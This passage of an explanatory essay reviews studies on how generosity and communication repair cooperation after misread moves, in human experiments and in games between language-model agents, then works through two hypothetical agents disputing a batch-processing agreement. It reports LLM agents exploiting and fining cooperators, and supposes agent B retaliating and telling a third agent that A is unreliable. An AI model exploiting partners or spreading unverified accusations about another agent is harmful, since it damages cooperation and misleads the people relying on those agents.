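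Generosity can do more than stop a cycle of retaliation. *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations* (Klapwijk and Van Lange, 2009) had people and a computer partner deliver parcels for each other in a simulated city. Slow deliveries earned the driver more but cost the other player even more. In some groups, roadblocks delayed the partner by seven seconds in three of the nine rounds. All participants knew roadblocks could occur.

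In the second of two studies, with 122 participants, the partner either matched the participant's last delivery time or was generous and delivered four seconds faster. Roadblocks reduced trust in the matching partner from 4.17 to 3.18 on a seven-point scale but hardly changed trust in the generous partner (4.30 and 4.22). Average cooperation did not differ significantly between the two partners. With roadblocks, however, cooperation increased over the game only with the generous partner.

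Klapwijk and Van Lange argue that generosity shows trust and makes people more willing to excuse the next delay. But they, too, collected the ratings only after the game. If they are right, generosity between A and B might make a later clarification easier to believe, but it doesn't correct the first misreading.

*How to cope with "noise" in social dilemmas* (2004) reports that communication about errors also helped people, reducing the damage to cooperation and to their impressions of their partner. In the second study, it helped only people with low trust. This finding may matter for agents that act for teams, since Reinders Folmer and colleagues found that people representing a group thought less well of their partner's intentions.

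### Talk between language models

Even one word can help language models coordinate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt. The models never cooperated without messages, but did so 48.3% of the time when each sent a one-word message.

The results were less encouraging when agents could punish each other. In another game, four agents each decided how many tokens to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied and shared out equally. Agents could then pay to fine one another. When the multiplier was 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but reduced average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents signalling cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

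When the fund quadrupled, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and earnings from 458 to 480. But at that rate, each of the four agents gets back a full token for every token it contributes, so it loses nothing by contributing and there is no longer a real dilemma. As in the experiment with people, messages helped most where the players already had good reason to cooperate.

Messages also make play steadier. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) found that cooperation fluctuated less from round to round when small models could write to each other, even though the prompt told them to treat messages with caution. In the later study by Lorè and colleagues, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five. Average earnings rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round.

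The agents in those games saw each other's moves exactly, so they had no misperceived moves to repair. Consistent play helps only if the agents have settled on the right move, because if B has judged A to be a cheat, B can defect consistently too.

### Repairing the budget agreement

Suppose that A did write "I'll hold off on the second batch", and that at noon B finds the batch untouched. B would do better to ask "I understood that you won't be processing batch 2. Is that right?" than "Are you still keeping to our agreement?" The first question lets A correct what B believes. A would answer yes to the second, and B might take that for a lie. A should reply with what it will do and when, without using "hold off" again.

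If B has already retaliated by skipping batch 3, A has to start the conversation. A can ask what B thinks happened and point to the afternoon slot in its queue. If A apologises, it can apologise for the wording. Once B understands its mistake and recognises that it is the offender, contrition can work. B can process batch 3 late or take on one of A's batches to make up for it.

Both agents should then correct any line in their notes saying that A backed out, and B can add that A uses "hold off" to mean a delay. If B has already told agent C that A is unreliable, B needs to withdraw that report.

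B shouldn't rely entirely on A's word. It can accept the explanation and check the folder again that evening. B loses nothing by waiting if A has processed the batch by then. If A hasn't, B has waited a few hours for a partner that may be lying, and it should require more than another message before accepting a second excuse. When the agents can't talk in time, B can still forgive about one apparent defection in three.
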